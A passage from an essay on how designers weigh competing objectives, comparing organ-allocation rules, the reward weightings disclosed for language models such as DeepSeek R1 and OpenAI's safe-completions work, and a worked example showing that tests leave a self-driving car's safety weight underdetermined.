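A 2020 simulation study of liver allocation by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues plotted the trade-offs between rules from seven distribution schemes and left the choice to policymakers. Wang distinguishes the choice between rules from the choice between patients. Once somebody has fixed a rule's parameters, the rule settles every case in advance, so the hard choice is the one between rules.

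The two approaches are more compatible than they look. Researchers at MIT, where Bertsimas works, later helped the lung committee explore how changing the weights would affect the outcomes. The committee still had to pick one point on the tradeoff curve, as any body that allocates organs must.

The liver network had not adopted a composite score by 2025. Under the rule it introduced in 2020, livers from most adult donors go first to patients in immediate danger, then to other candidates in bands of medical urgency. Within each band, the network offers the liver to candidates within 150 nautical miles of the donor hospital, then 250, then 500. A patient with an urgency score of 37 who is 490 miles away comes before one with a score of 36 in the donor hospital's city, because 37 begins a higher band. Scores of 33 and 36 are in the same band, so a patient with a score of 33 who is 149 miles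 away comes before one with a score of 36 who is 151 miles away.

In the first case, one point of urgency outweighs nearly 500 miles, and in the second, two miles outweigh three points. The rule contains no weights, but it still fixes the trade-off between urgency and distance, and does so less consistently than a weighted sum would. A composite score at least makes the exchange rate visible, so people can object to it.

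### Language models

Developers of language models say much less about how they combine rewards. One exception is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described the training of its reasoning model R1 in *Nature* in 2025. The reward for R1-Zero, an early version trained mainly on mathematics, coding and logic, was the sum of two equally weighted terms, one for a correct answer and one for the required format.

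For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward term for language consistency, which is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the intended language. Without it, the model tended to mix Chinese and English. DeepSeek's tests showed that the term slightly lowered performance, but the company kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. Developers rarely disclose a trade-off along with its effect on performance and their reason for accepting it, as DeepSeek did here. The report does not explain why the term has a weight of 1 rather than, say, 0.5.

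DeepSeek trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, the first on 66,000 pairs of answers and the second on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. Each general request belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and only the matching model scored the answers, so the two scores were never added for the same answer. The balance between helpfulness and safety therefore depends on how many requests of each kind the training includes and how much each reward varies, rather than on an explicit weight.

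The helpfulness data also leave out many of the cases where completeness might fail. Another DeepSeek model judged each pair of answers four times, and the company kept only pairs whose average scores differed clearly enough. A reward model trained on these pairs still ranks the kinds of pairs that the company discarded, but only by extrapolating.

In its 2025 work on "safe completions", which it used for GPT-5, OpenAI scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the two scores instead of taking a weighted sum. An answer that scores 0 for safety therefore gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. The trade-off between safety and helpfulness varies with the scores. If an answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, a small gain in safety raises the reward 1.8 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. If the scores are reversed, it raises the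 reward only about 0.56 times as much. This seems sensible, since it makes safety count most for answers that are helpful but risky. Multiplication still ranks every pair of answers, and OpenAI has not presented the particular trade-off rates as anybody's judgement.

Other reports describe the rewards but not how they are weighted. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 (2025) describes training on more than twenty kinds of task with three types of reward: fixed rules, a model that compares the answer with a reference, and a model that judges without one. It doesn't explain how the company put the three on a common scale. DeepSeek's reports on its V3.2 models, from later in 2025, mention a length penalty and a language-consistency reward alongside the reward for correct results. They say that length and language consistency each have to be balanced against accuracy, but don't give the weights.

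In January 2026, Anthropic published a long statement of the priorities it wants its Claude models to have, without a formula for combining them. The priorities are, in order, safety (in the sense of not undermining human oversight), ethics, the company's more specific guidelines, and helpfulness. Anthropic calls this ordering "holistic rather than strict", meaning that higher priorities should generally dominate but the model should still weigh all of them together. This excludes a lexicographic rule without specifying a weighted sum.

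Anthropic's statement of preferences is carefully considered and leaves room for cases that its priorities do not settle. Training still has to turn it into numbers at some point, and the statement gives reasons for the preferences without specifying the exchange rates between them or how to set them. OpenAI's work on safe completions describes how the scores combine, but not why a given exchange rate is right.

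### What tests settle and what they leave to the weights

Engineers can reply that a weight is a setting, like the gain on an amplifier, and that they don't use it to state what anything is worth. They judge the weight by what the system does, and would change it if the system did something bad.

Much of the evidence suggests that weights are an unreliable guide to what designers want. The modest weight on obstacles in Apollo's planner is harmless if the separate collision check works. Twitter's engineers first chose their weights to even out differences in how common each behaviour was. Participants in the experiment by Booth and colleagues knew what they wanted but wrote rewards that expressed something else, so anyone who inferred their goals from those rewards would have been wrong more than half the time.

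But this defence relies on somebody measuring the right behaviour and acting on it. The lung network found the problem with blood type within about six months and corrected it. Facebook introduced its fivefold weight on emoji reactions in 2017 and did not cut the weight on the angry reaction to zero until September 2020. According to the internal documents that Milli and colleagues cite, that weight had led to more misinformation and toxicity. An A/B test that measures engagement will not reveal such a problem, because angry posts are engaging.

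Tests also fail to rule out many weights. Suppose a car's engineers score options on safety and progress, with weights that sum to 1, and test the car in two scenarios. In the first, the car must choose waiting at (10, 0) over a risky turn at (2, 10), which requires a safety weight above 0.56. In the second, it must choose a nearly safe turn at (9.8, 10) over waiting at (9.9, 0), which requires a safety weight below 0.99. Any safety weight between 0.56 and 0.99 passes both tests.

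Now the car meets a situation that the engineers did not test. It can wait, which scores (10, 0), or turn, which scores (7, 10), with safety as the first number. A car with a safety weight of 0.6 turns, because turning scores 8.2 and waiting scores 6. A car with a safety weight of 0.9 waits, because waiting scores 9 and turning scores 7.3. Both cars passed the same tests, and nobody decided whether waiting or turning is right here.

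The engineers have therefore endorsed a range of weights, much like the sets of weights that represent incomplete preferences. They can fairly say that they never claimed a turn at (7, 10) was better than waiting. But they had to release the car with a single weight, and that weight determines whether the car turns. The pedestrian bears the risk even if the engineers consider the weight only a setting.

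Engineers could narrow the gap by searching for situations in which different sets of weights that pass their tests lead to different choices. Some of these situations would be easy to decide and would become further tests. Someone responsible for the system should review the rest before release, much as the lung committee reviewed simulated deaths and travel distances before settling on its weights.
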